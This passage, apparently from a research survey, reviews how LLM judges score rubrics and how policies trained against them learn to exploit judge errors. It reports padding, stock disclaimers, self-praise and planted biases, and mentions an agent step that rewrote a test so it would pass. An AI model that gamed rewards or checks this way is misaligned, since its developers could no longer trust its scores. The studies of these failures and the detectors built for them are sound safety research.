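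On HealthBench, where many items are matters of opinion, they compared each judge with the majority vote of five judges from different families. Gemma-3-4B showed the largest shift, adding nearly 11 points out of 100 to its own score beyond its general leniency. That figure somewhat overstates its favouritism, because several weak judges from other families also overrated Gemma-3-4B by 3 to 5 points. GPT-5 added between 4 and 5 points to its own score, enough to change the order of leading models on a ranking, but it may sometimes have been right when the panel was wrong. Llama judges showed no preference for their own answers.

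Judges showed more self-preference on items that describe a fault than on items that describe a merit. Self-preference was also higher on items about communication and about when to refer a patient to emergency care, and lower on items about following instructions. The items most prone to self-preference are therefore often the ones most needed to catch bad work.

Self-preference on IFEval was much stronger when a judge compared two answers directly than when it scored them separately. Judging items one by one was no better than asking for a single score, and slightly worse than marking the whole list at once. However, the judges saw the same criteria in every format, and the "single score" was an estimate of the fraction of items met. The study therefore shows that self-preference persists when judges have a rubric, but not how strong it would be without one. A majority vote of judges from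 five families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

### The order of the list

A rubric also introduces a new source of bias, the order in which the prompt lists things. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that choosing a score from a list of descriptions is much like answering a multiple-choice question. They had six open models score written texts from 1 to 5, reading each text ten times with the score descriptions reordered so that every score appeared twice in every position. A judge whose scores depend only on the text should pick each position 20% of the time.

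When scoring news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, picking it 28% of the time and the last 17%. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference. The direction of the bias depends on the model, so no single order avoids it for every judge.

Using only two options doesn't eliminate position bias. With a two-point scale, Gemma-3-27B's average bias was equivalent to choosing one position about 59% of the time instead of 50%. For five of the six judges, the bias was smallest with three or five options. These were short and long versions of ordinary quality scales, so the result may not apply to factual yes-or-no items, but it is evidence against assuming that binary questions automatically reduce bias.

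The order of the criteria also affects scores. When a judge scored several criteria in one prompt, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score in 58 of 60 tests. The gap between the best and worst positions was typically 0.2 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale, and the largest was 0.8. Rating each criterion in a separate prompt avoids this problem entirely but requires many more calls.

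In best-of-n selection, the order can affect which candidate wins. Xu and colleagues compared the usual order with the average over ten rearrangements and found a different winner among four candidates on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias probably causes only part of this, because GPT-OSS-120B had almost no consistent bias, yet its winner still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. A judge that reads the same order every time tends to give the same whole-number score every time, so good candidates often tie, and averaging over different orders breaks the ties. Either way, a developer who uses a single fixed order lets an arbitrary choice decide many close comparisons.

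Telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect. Showing them two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, cut the bias by about a third. Averaging over several random orders worked better. Using three orders achieved about two-thirds of the gain in agreement with human ratings that ten orders did, and using five achieved about 85%. Judges that started with little bias gained less.

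### Biases reduced, kept and added

A specific, well-informed rubric usually makes a judge of agent work more accurate. The judge is less influenced by qualities irrelevant to the task, such as fluency when the agent only has to return data. The earlier comparisons of trained models suggest that such a rubric also reduces the bias towards length. But the gain depends heavily on what the rubric's writer knows. A generic rubric, or one that assumes a website has features it lacks, can make the judge less accurate than having no rubric.

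Judges still show self-preference when they use a rubric. This bias may be strongest where the judge and the agent share the same misunderstanding, because a rubric makes the question clearer but doesn't correct mistakes in reasoning. Rubrics also introduce new biases. Judges are sensitive to the order of the criteria, and listing score descriptions creates another bias.

Developers can reduce most of these problems by collecting more judgments. Ding's method needs about 40 calls for a typical WebArena trajectory, which has eight steps, each scored on five dimensions. Repeating each call with three random orders of the score descriptions would raise the total to 120, and also using judges from five model families would raise it to 600. That may be practical for an evaluation of a few hundred trajectories, but training can involve millions. Developers who train on rubric scores are therefore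 likely to use a single judge and a single order, which would leave many consistent errors in the scores the policy learns from.

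## What training against a rubric does: judge errors and missing items

When a policy's rubric score rises during training, some of the gain may come from judge errors. In a study Scale AI published in May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much, then tested whether a judge that rarely errs is enough to keep the score meaningful. They studied written answers in medicine and science, not agents.

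### One judge trains, three others re-grade

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. Each question came with a weighted rubric from RubricHub, a public collection, and the reward was the weighted sum. They trained the model four times, once for each combination of the two subjects and two judges, with all other settings the same.

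Mahmoud and colleagues chose the judges by comparing several candidates with the majority vote of a reference panel on answers from the untrained model. GPT-4o-mini, their weak judge, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical items and 75.8% of science items. GPT-OSS-120B, their strong judge, agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. The weak judge's errors were mostly too generous. In science, it wrongly accepted 19.8% of all items and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

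The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each from a different company. Every 25 training steps, the panel graded the policy's answers to the same 300 test questions in each subject. It used the same rubrics and formula as the training judge, so any gap between the two scores comes from the judges.

With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose steeply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score was 0.25 for the untrained model, 0.38 for the policy at step 250, and 0.36 at step 450. So the policy got better at meeting the rubric at first, but roughly the second half of the training raised only GPT-4o-mini's score.

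Results were similar on HealthBench, whose rubrics were not used in training. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The paper describes this as losing a quarter of the gain, but its figures give about a fifth. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450.

### How much new credit is undeserved

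A total score mixes what the policy could already do with what training has just taught it. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore look only at items that the training judge has started to credit since the last check, and ask what share of them the panel rejects. They call this the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N)

The sums run over every item of every test question. Here w is the item's weight, N is 1 if the training judge credits the item now but did not 25 steps earlier, and J is 1 if all three panel judges say the answer doesn't meet it. In an invented example, a medical answer has five items:

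| Item | Weight | Credited 25 steps ago | Credited now | Panel judges who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the likely illness | 2 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Gives the correct dose | 5 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Recommends a follow-up visit | 3 | No | Yes | 3 |
| Lists three warning signs | 4 | No | Yes | 1 |
| Explains how the drug works | 3 | No | No | 0 |

The newly credited items have a total weight of 5 + 3 + 4 = 12. The panel unanimously rejects only the dose, so the exploitation rate is 5/12, or 42%. Two of the three panel judges also reject the warning signs, but only unanimous rejections count as exploitation, so the rate is a cautious estimate.

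| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The weak judge's rates were high from the start, even though it had wrongly accepted only 10.3% of all medical items, because the untrained model met only about a quarter of the rubric by weight and most items were still unmet. Wrongly accepting even a small share of those items produces a lot of false credit compared with the few items the policy really learns to meet in 25 steps.

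The rise in the rate is harder to interpret than its level, because the rate can rise without the judge making more mistakes. If the judge wrongly credits 100 points in every period, while the points that the policy newly deserves fall from 150 to 50 because it has stopped improving, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. Some of the rise in medicine probably happened this way. But the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off, and mistakes that came and went at a constant rate would not have caused that, so the policy must also have been accumulating undeserved credit.

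Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave these models higher scores, but their exploitation rates also began near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

Another team at Scale AI found the same pattern with newer models and unfamiliar rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on the hardest part of HealthBench. Scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a judge not used in training, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. In science, Claude's scores fell 22 points from their peak within 600 steps.

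A judge that is always equally strict or lenient could explain a constant gap between two such curves, but it couldn't make one fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues admit this doesn't rule out a stronger judge whose errors change as the answers change. They also read the policy's answers and found problems that are hard to attribute to errors in Claude's judging. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

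### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of undeserved credit from their four main runs. For each, GPT-5.4 read the item and all the judges' explanations, and wrote one sentence on why the training judge had been fooled. The sentences fell into three groups of similar size. The answers in this table are invented, as are the first two items:

| Error | Share | Item | What the answer does |
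|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for part of a requirement | 36.0% | Tells the patient to stop the drug and see a doctor within a day | Only says to stop the drug |
| Credit for something the answer never states | 34.6% | States that the drug is unsafe in pregnancy | Suggests that pregnant patients ask about alternatives |
| Credit for a loose match | 29.4% | States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy | Says that pregnancy changes the blood |

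The judges' most common mistake, at 32.9%, was accepting an item when the answer met only one of its two requirements. They did this even though their instructions told them to accept an item only if the answer met every part of it.

The second group, 16.6% of the total, includes answers that make the required claim but leave out the reason or qualification that the item also asks for. With the first group included, just over half of the undeserved credit went to items that asked for more than one thing. The case for rubrics depends on items being narrow questions, and many of these weren't. A designer could split some of them, but that wouldn't reduce the errors in the third group.

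GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and at every stage of training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general difficulties in checking rubrics. That is plausible, but GPT-5.4 described every case, a smaller model from the same family sorted them into categories, and broad categories can make different judges look more alike than they are.

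### How far to trust the panel

All of these figures depend on the panel's unanimous rejections being correct. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this assumption on separate sets of answers that medical and science experts had marked item by item, with about 3,200 marks in each subject. They used the macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to how well a judge handles passes and failures and has a maximum of 100.

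| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Members of the panel | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Panel's unanimous rejections | 80.5 | 80.3 |

By this standard, the strong training judge is as good as the panel of models that re-grades its work. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of the strong judge's new credits, but some of these rejections may be disagreements between equally capable judges, and the panel could be wrong in some of them. The evidence against the weak judge is stronger, because that judge clearly agrees less with the experts and has a far higher exploitation rate.

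A score of about 80 roughly matches how often human graders agree with each other on similar material, so the panel may be near the limit of what this test can detect. However, the expert-marked answers came from older GPT-4 models that had not trained against any of these judges. A panel that grades ordinary answers well can still be fooled by a policy trained for hundreds of steps to score well with judges, as happened in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where an invented rule against essays fooled the judge.

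The researchers also ran each configuration only once, because they had limited computing power. They estimated the uncertainty from their choice of test questions, but not how much the results would vary if they trained again with a different random seed. The weak judge's result is unlikely to be due to chance, because policies of three sizes showed a similar climb.

### Better with the rubric, worse without it

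Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether judge error was the only problem, using the medical policy that had trained with the strong judge. The three panel models compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 questions, once with the rubrics and once without them.

The three judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Both methods gave a clear winner on 432 questions, and on 304 of these the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it. Because the same three models judged both ways, the disagreement points to a rubric gap.

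The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Training with a stronger judge limited the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by about one point with the strong judge. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one, though the model trained with the strong judge still won only 37.6% of the science comparisons.

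The judges in the rubric-free condition still had some criteria. Their instructions defined five qualities, two of which, conciseness and relevance, penalise padding. The instructions also told the judges to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is sensible advice, but it describes the trained model's main weakness and tells the judges to penalise it.

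The rating for factual correctness also depends on length, because the instructions tie it to the number of errors. One or two minor errors earn a 5, while five or more false claims earn a 1. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, averaging 5,778 characters compared with 2,086, and they contained more claims of every kind. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed individual questions through training, answers that covered more of the required content had more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly varied with coverage. The trained model may therefore have been about as accurate per claim as before, although three errors in a long answer can still be worse for a patient than one in a short answer.

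The judge's instructions can change the result a great deal. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) at KAIST and Carnegie Mellon judged their own policies with the instructions from the Scale AI study and then with a different set. One policy, trained with an experimental reward, beat the untrained model on 14.3% of medical questions under the first set and 65.2% under the second. They didn't report a result under the second set for a policy trained on an ordinary rubric. It is therefore less certain that judges prefer the untrained model than that the answers became longer and less focused.

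The preference was also weaker on HealthBench, where the trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points and the judges without rubrics chose the untrained model in 57% of clear cases. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller because HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced. But the model never trained on those rubrics, and the judges who gave these ratings didn't see them. A simpler explanation is that the answers grew less, to 1.7 times their original length.

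### Items that reward presence

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the rubric gap to what the items reward. Presence items reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, while absence items reward it for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented eligibility rule. They had a language model sort 12,956 items from 500 rubrics, and presence items carried 90.2% of the weight.

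| What the item rewards | Share of weight | Met by untrained model | Met by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of things | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentioning a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence items** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Avoiding a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
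| Being correct throughout | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence items** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The policy improved most on the items that were easiest to meet. The share of disclaimer items it met more than doubled, and a stock sentence is often enough to meet those. The share it met of items requiring specific statements, which usually depend on knowing the answer, rose by about a third as many percentage points.

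Longer answers also met more presence items. For the same question at different stages of training, the correlation between length and the share of items met was 0.53 for presence items and essentially zero for absence items. Pooling answers across questions would hide the link between higher scores and more false claims, because hard questions produce both low rubric scores and many errors.

These are still correlations, as the researchers acknowledge. Their explanation would be stronger if changing the rubric changed the outcome, and they suggest giving absence items more weight as one such test. Ryu and colleagues have since run that test with the same medical questions and starting model but a different training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

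The pattern was nearly the same with the ordinary rubric score. The share of presence items met rose by 15.0 points, the share of absence items met fell by 3.2 points, and the trained model beat the untrained one on only 3.1% of the medical test questions and 7.1% of the HealthBench questions. The 3.1% may make the loss of quality look larger than it is, because the answers averaged 9,195 characters, close to the 2,000-token limit, and many were probably cut off.

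The researchers then had a language model increase the weights of the absence items. The trained model's win rate rose from 3.1% to 8.5% on the medical test but fell from 7.1% to 6.3% on HealthBench, and its answers stayed about the same length. The balance of weights therefore can't be the whole explanation. Changing the weights doesn't penalize faults that the rubric leaves out.

The win rate on the medical test rose to 68.0% when the reward also checked whether each sentence was true and necessary. This is the best evidence so far that missing penalties cause the damage, but the damage could still come from judging items separately and adding up the scores.

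### A warning from the policy itself

Checking a policy with three frontier judges every 25 steps is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalization gap. The policy first writes answers with the rubric in view, ten for each of 300 questions. The researchers then compute how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

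gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric)] / length of the answer in tokens

The gap is normally negative. A value of −0.2 means that each token is on average about 82% as likely without the rubric as with it. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer as though it had read the rubric.

This works because a model that can see the rubric already satisfies it well. The panel gave the untrained model 0.75 on medical questions when its prompt included the rubric, while the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above about 0.38 without the rubric. Answers written with the rubric stayed at or slightly above 0.75 throughout training, so they provide a stable target.

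In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving at about the same time as the panel's score, and its best value always came within 100 steps of the panel's. The weak judge's own score kept rising until the end or close to it, so watching that score would not have shown when to stop training. Answer length doesn't seem to explain the result, since answers grew most in the runs where the gap stalled.

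The signal has less practical value than those correlations suggest. In the three medical runs with the weak judge, stopping where the gap was best would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's peak score, and stopping where the training score was highest would have lost only 0.45% to 1.81%. Overtraining in these runs mostly wasted compute and did little to lower the rubric score.

The measure also can't detect items missing from the rubric, because it only tracks whether the policy answers as the rubric prescribes. With the strong judge in medicine, the gap kept closing until the end of training, which by this measure was a success. But when the panel judged answers without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's to this policy's.

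### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which biases a judge has or when a policy will find them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this measurable by planting biases of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, calculates the reward as

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

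where the bonus is 1 if the answer has some irrelevant feature and 0 if it doesn't. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B gives the rubric score and another looks for the feature. The policy, Qwen3-4B, sees only the sum, but the researchers can follow the two parts separately.

The experiments used four features as planted biases: certain words, a polite closing, praise of the answer itself and a rigid three-part format. Each was planted in one run on instruction-following requests and one on health conversations. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, and from then on the reward kept rising while the rubric score stagnated or fell. It did not exploit the polite closing in the instruction-following run or the three-part format in the health run, probably because it rarely produced those features by chance.

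Wang and colleagues define the start of hacking as the training step when the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature both pass set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The last column gives the score on a related benchmark after training. The untrained model scored 31.7 for instructions and 42.8 for health.

| Task | Planted bias | Hacking starts | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
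|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Certain words | Step 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | Step 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Polite closing | Step 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | Step 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

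The odds ratio measures whether good answers already tended to have the feature during the first 60 steps, before any hacking:

odds ratio = (odds of the feature in good answers) / (odds of the feature in poor answers)

An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in good answers. Policies generally found biases toward such features sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces whatever good answers happen to contain, so the feature spreads before the bonus has much effect. This is reasonable, but it rests on six runs, and the odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature is overall. Rarity might explain just as well why policies found self-praise late, since Wang and colleagues also use it to explain the two runs without hacking.

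Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most harm on both tasks, leaving the policy well below the untrained model. The self-praising instruction policy still scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the harm.

Once a policy had found a bias, its use of the feature usually grew by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the format, which may have spread more slowly because it was harder to write. When asked for each feature, the untrained model produced the format 66% of the time and the other three at least 95% of the time. Changing the size of the bonus had almost no effect on how quickly the format spread, but a larger bonus did make hacking start earlier. In the health run where the feature was certain words, hacking started at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with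 a bonus of 1.

CHERRL provides the controlled comparison that the Scale AI study lacks, because its hacked and clean runs differ only in the judge's bias. But that bias is cruder than most judge errors. The biased judge awards half the maximum rubric score for a surface feature, whereas a real judge makes many smaller mistakes about what particular items require. The researchers also tested only one small policy, with one bias at a time.

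### Detecting hacking from the training logs

Wang and colleagues knew when hacking had started, so they could test whether an observer would detect it from the training logs. They built an agent on Qwen3.5-plus that reads logs containing the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early and late answers, guesses what the policy is exploiting, measures how often that feature appears at different steps, and then narrows down when the hacking started.

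| Detector | Runs where it noticed hacking | Average error in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent | 6 of 6 | 20 steps |
| Claude Code with the same Qwen model | 6 of 6 | 33 steps |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 46 steps |
| Fixed monitor | 3 of 6 | 72 steps |
| Fixed monitor that also sees scores | 3 of 6 | 100 steps |

The fixed monitors used the same Qwen model to read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, but they didn't compare the steps. A friendly closing, such as one inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more, looks harmless in any single answer and becomes suspicious only when it spreads to most answers. Comparing only the beginning and the end isn't enough either. In an early trial with another model, the agent made only that comparison and placed the start of hacking at step 631 instead of 116.

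The specialised agent cost about five cents per run, so a developer could afford to use it throughout training. But all six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm on a run without any. The planted features were also easy to count once the agent had guessed them. But answers that gradually get longer and less focused, like those in the Scale AI study, have no specific phrase to search for, and some of the extra length may be useful.

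## Adding up items, and how easy points pay for a missed essential

Mahmoud and colleagues blame the worse answers on faults that the rubric leaves out. Another explanation is that the list of items is fine, but adding up their weighted scores causes the problem. In a sum, points for easy items make up for points lost on hard ones, an effect researchers call compensation. This is how Step A outscored Step B in the billing example despite finding no decisive evidence.

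### Equal pay for unequal work

Under a weighted sum, a policy's expected score is the weighted average of its chances of meeting each item. If two items have the same weight, raising the chance of meeting either one by the same amount adds the same to the score, even when one improvement takes difficult clinical reasoning and the other takes one stock sentence.

Suppose a medical rubric has 30 items of equal weight, and one of them is deciding correctly whether the patient needs emergency care. With the same amount of training, a policy could raise its chance of deciding correctly from 50% to 60%, or its chance of including each of five routine reminders from 40% to 90%. The first change adds 0.003 to the expected score and the second adds 0.083, about 25 times as much.

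Weighting items by importance only partly fixes this. Gunjal and colleagues' prompt for generating rubrics describes an essential item as one whose "omission invalidates the response". But in their weighted sum, an answer that omits an essential fact (weight 1.0) can make up the whole loss by satisfying one important item (0.7) and one optional item (0.3).

Items with equal weights may still differ in influence. When a judge scores items on a continuous scale, such as the log odds it gives to "yes" over "no", an item's influence also depends on the gap between its average scores when met and when unmet. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured these gaps with Mistral-7B as the judge. The average gap was 22 and the standard deviation about 9, so an item one standard deviation above the average counts about 2.5 times as much as an item one below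 it. Equalizing the gaps made the rankings worse, partly because it magnified the judge's noise on items with small gaps. Fan and colleagues treat an answer as better whenever it meets more items, so their tests can't show whether compensation does harm.

When item scores are added up, a policy that gets the emergency decision wrong can make up the lost points on easy items, but the mistake itself never earns points. Compensation should therefore do the most damage when the easy material also gets in the way of the important part, for instance by burying it.

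### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this explanation on written answers, mostly in medicine. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on medical questions, each with about 30 rubric items. Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model, judged each item, and the reward was the weighted sum of the item scores.

A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the answers on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on the items written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. One of these criteria is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

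Averaged over three runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and, according to the judge, met neither of the two physicians' criteria for the case. One required an emergency referral concise enough to be noticed, and the other required the answer either to ask for the missing details or to say what to do in each likely situation.

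The size of the fall depends on the judge. Appropriateness fell by 8 points when scored by Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, and by 19.3 points (from 33.7 to 14.4) when scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's marks matched physicians' marks nearly as well as physicians' marks matched each other (balanced F1 scores of 0.62 and 0.65), so the direction of the result looks reliable.

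Before any training, the researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming something from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer that drops its main recommendation and mentions one more checklist term would therefore score about six points higher. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward.

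### Items that must hold together

The proposed repair, ProRubric, changes what counts as one scored unit. Before training, a language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. For a patient with worrying symptoms, these might be ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns credit only if all its items hold:

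group score = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

reward = Σ(group weight × group score) / Σ(group weights)

Here q is 1 if the answer complies with an item and 0 if not, and a group's weight is the total weight of its items. This all-or-nothing rule is a conjunction.

The value of meeting one item now depends on how much of its group the policy already meets, so scattered easy points are worth little and the last missing item in a group is worth a lot. If three equally weighted items together carry 30% of the total weight, each is worth 0.10 in a sum. In a group, assuming the policy meets the items independently, meeting one adds 0.24 on average if the policy meets each of the other two 90% of the time, but only 0.01 if it meets each of them 20% of the time.

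In practice, the language model rewrites each group as a short description, and the judge gives the whole group one yes or no instead of multiplying separate marks. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole group fail, however good the rest is.

One training question comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 rubric items become four groups. The emergency group requires the answer to send the person to urgent in-person care, and its failure clause applies if the answer makes the situation sound non-urgent. But this group has only 59 of the 233 points, while the group about possible diagnoses has 118 because its items had more total weight in the original list. ProRubric adds up the groups, so easy groups can still compensate for a missed essential one, and an answer that misses the emergency can earn up to 75%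 of the reward.

Grouping does reverse the order of the two steps in the billing example, with the same items and weights:

| Group | Weight | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the failing test and states a hypothesis | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Runs a relevant command and obtains evidence that separates the hypothesis from its rival | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Changes no unrelated file | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 6 |

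Step A loses the two points it had for printing the billing log, because the log didn't settle anything. Step B keeps its 6/10.

This result depends on how the items are grouped, though. A designer could just as sensibly group the hypothesis, the command and the evidence, since they describe one piece of reasoning. Step A would then score 3/10 and Step B 1/10, because Step B has no stated hypothesis.

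Step C, which rewrote the test to make it pass, falls from 7/10 to 5/10 under the grouping in the table. A failure clause against changing the expected total would make no difference in the evidence group, where Step C already scores zero. To lower the score, the clause would have to go in another group or cancel the whole reward. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the whole reward by zero if an answer violates any item written to prevent hacking. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the same when an answer about an image fails an essential item. Some agent developers also cancel the reward after a forbidden action.

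### Same items, different arithmetic

To find out what caused the fall in appropriateness, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares several versions of the medical training. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
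| Weighted sum, critical items count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same items in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |

Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. The version with triple weights, which also ignored duplicate and formatting items, did no better than the ordinary sum. This is evidence against the simplest fix in the billing example, giving the decisive item more weight.

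A strong penalty for moving away from the untrained model brought appropriateness back to 49.3. But coverage then reached only 28.4, so the policy had mostly stopped learning.

Grouping the items without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, or about a third. Letting the judge read the whole list and give one score recovered nearly 40%, as much as ProRubric did. The researchers also tried ProRubric with partial credit for each group, which reached 36.3, and they don't claim that requiring every item in a group is better. In all the successful versions, no item earns points by itself. The single-score result also fits the medical experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, where a rubric-guided overall score beat the weighted sum.

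Repeating the edits from before training helps explain how grouping works. With the original items in groups, naming a checklist item no longer raised the score (−0.3 points). Deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 0.8 points, and by 2.2 under ProRubric. Grouping seems to have removed the reward for padding without much increasing the penalty for missing an essential. This may be because the untrained model's answers already failed most groups, so missing another item in those groups didn't lower the score further.

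These controls don't completely isolate the effect of the arithmetic. A judge that gives one verdict on a group reads the answer differently from one that marks 30 items, and may be harder to fool. Judge error probably played some part, since Doubao-lite passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on about 28% of the physicians' criteria before training and about 45% afterwards. A cleaner test would keep the judge's marks on single items and change only the formula that combines them.

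### When one item depends on another

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, ran tests closer to that, again on written answers. In their method, GEAR, a language model marks which items depend on which. Credit for using evidence may depend on the facts being right, for example. A penalty for leaving out a medical caveat should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. When an item depends on one other item, GEAR adjusts its score as follows:

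adjusted score = score × (P + (1 − P) × λ)

P is the adjusted score of an item's prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit the item keeps if that prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the item applies only if the prerequisite holds. If an item has several prerequisites, GEAR multiplies by one such factor for each.

In the billing example, a designer could make the decisive evidence a strong prerequisite for credit on the hypothesis. Step A would then keep 0.4 of its two points for the hypothesis and score 5.4/10, while Step B would stay at 6/10.

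Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each way of combining the marks and averaged the scores on three rubric benchmarks, in medicine, writing and law:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Conditions written into the items, then summed | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Strict gating uses the same dependencies as GEAR but removes all credit when a prerequisite fails. It did worse than the plain sum, whereas ProRubric's strict groups did better. The difference may come from how the judge works. Strict gating combines separate marks from a fairly small judge, so one wrong mark can remove credit from several other items. On human-labelled cases, strict gating kept only 23% of the credit that answers deserved, while GEAR kept 65%. ProRubric's judge gives one verdict per group, so its mistakes don't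 compound in this way. The comparison suggests that part of ProRubric's benefit comes from how the judge reads a group, not just from requiring every item to hold.

It also matters which items depend on which. On the medical benchmark, randomly rewired dependencies scored 55.8, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7. Writing the conditions into the items recovered about half of GEAR's gain, so part of the sum's apparent weakness comes from how people or models word the items.

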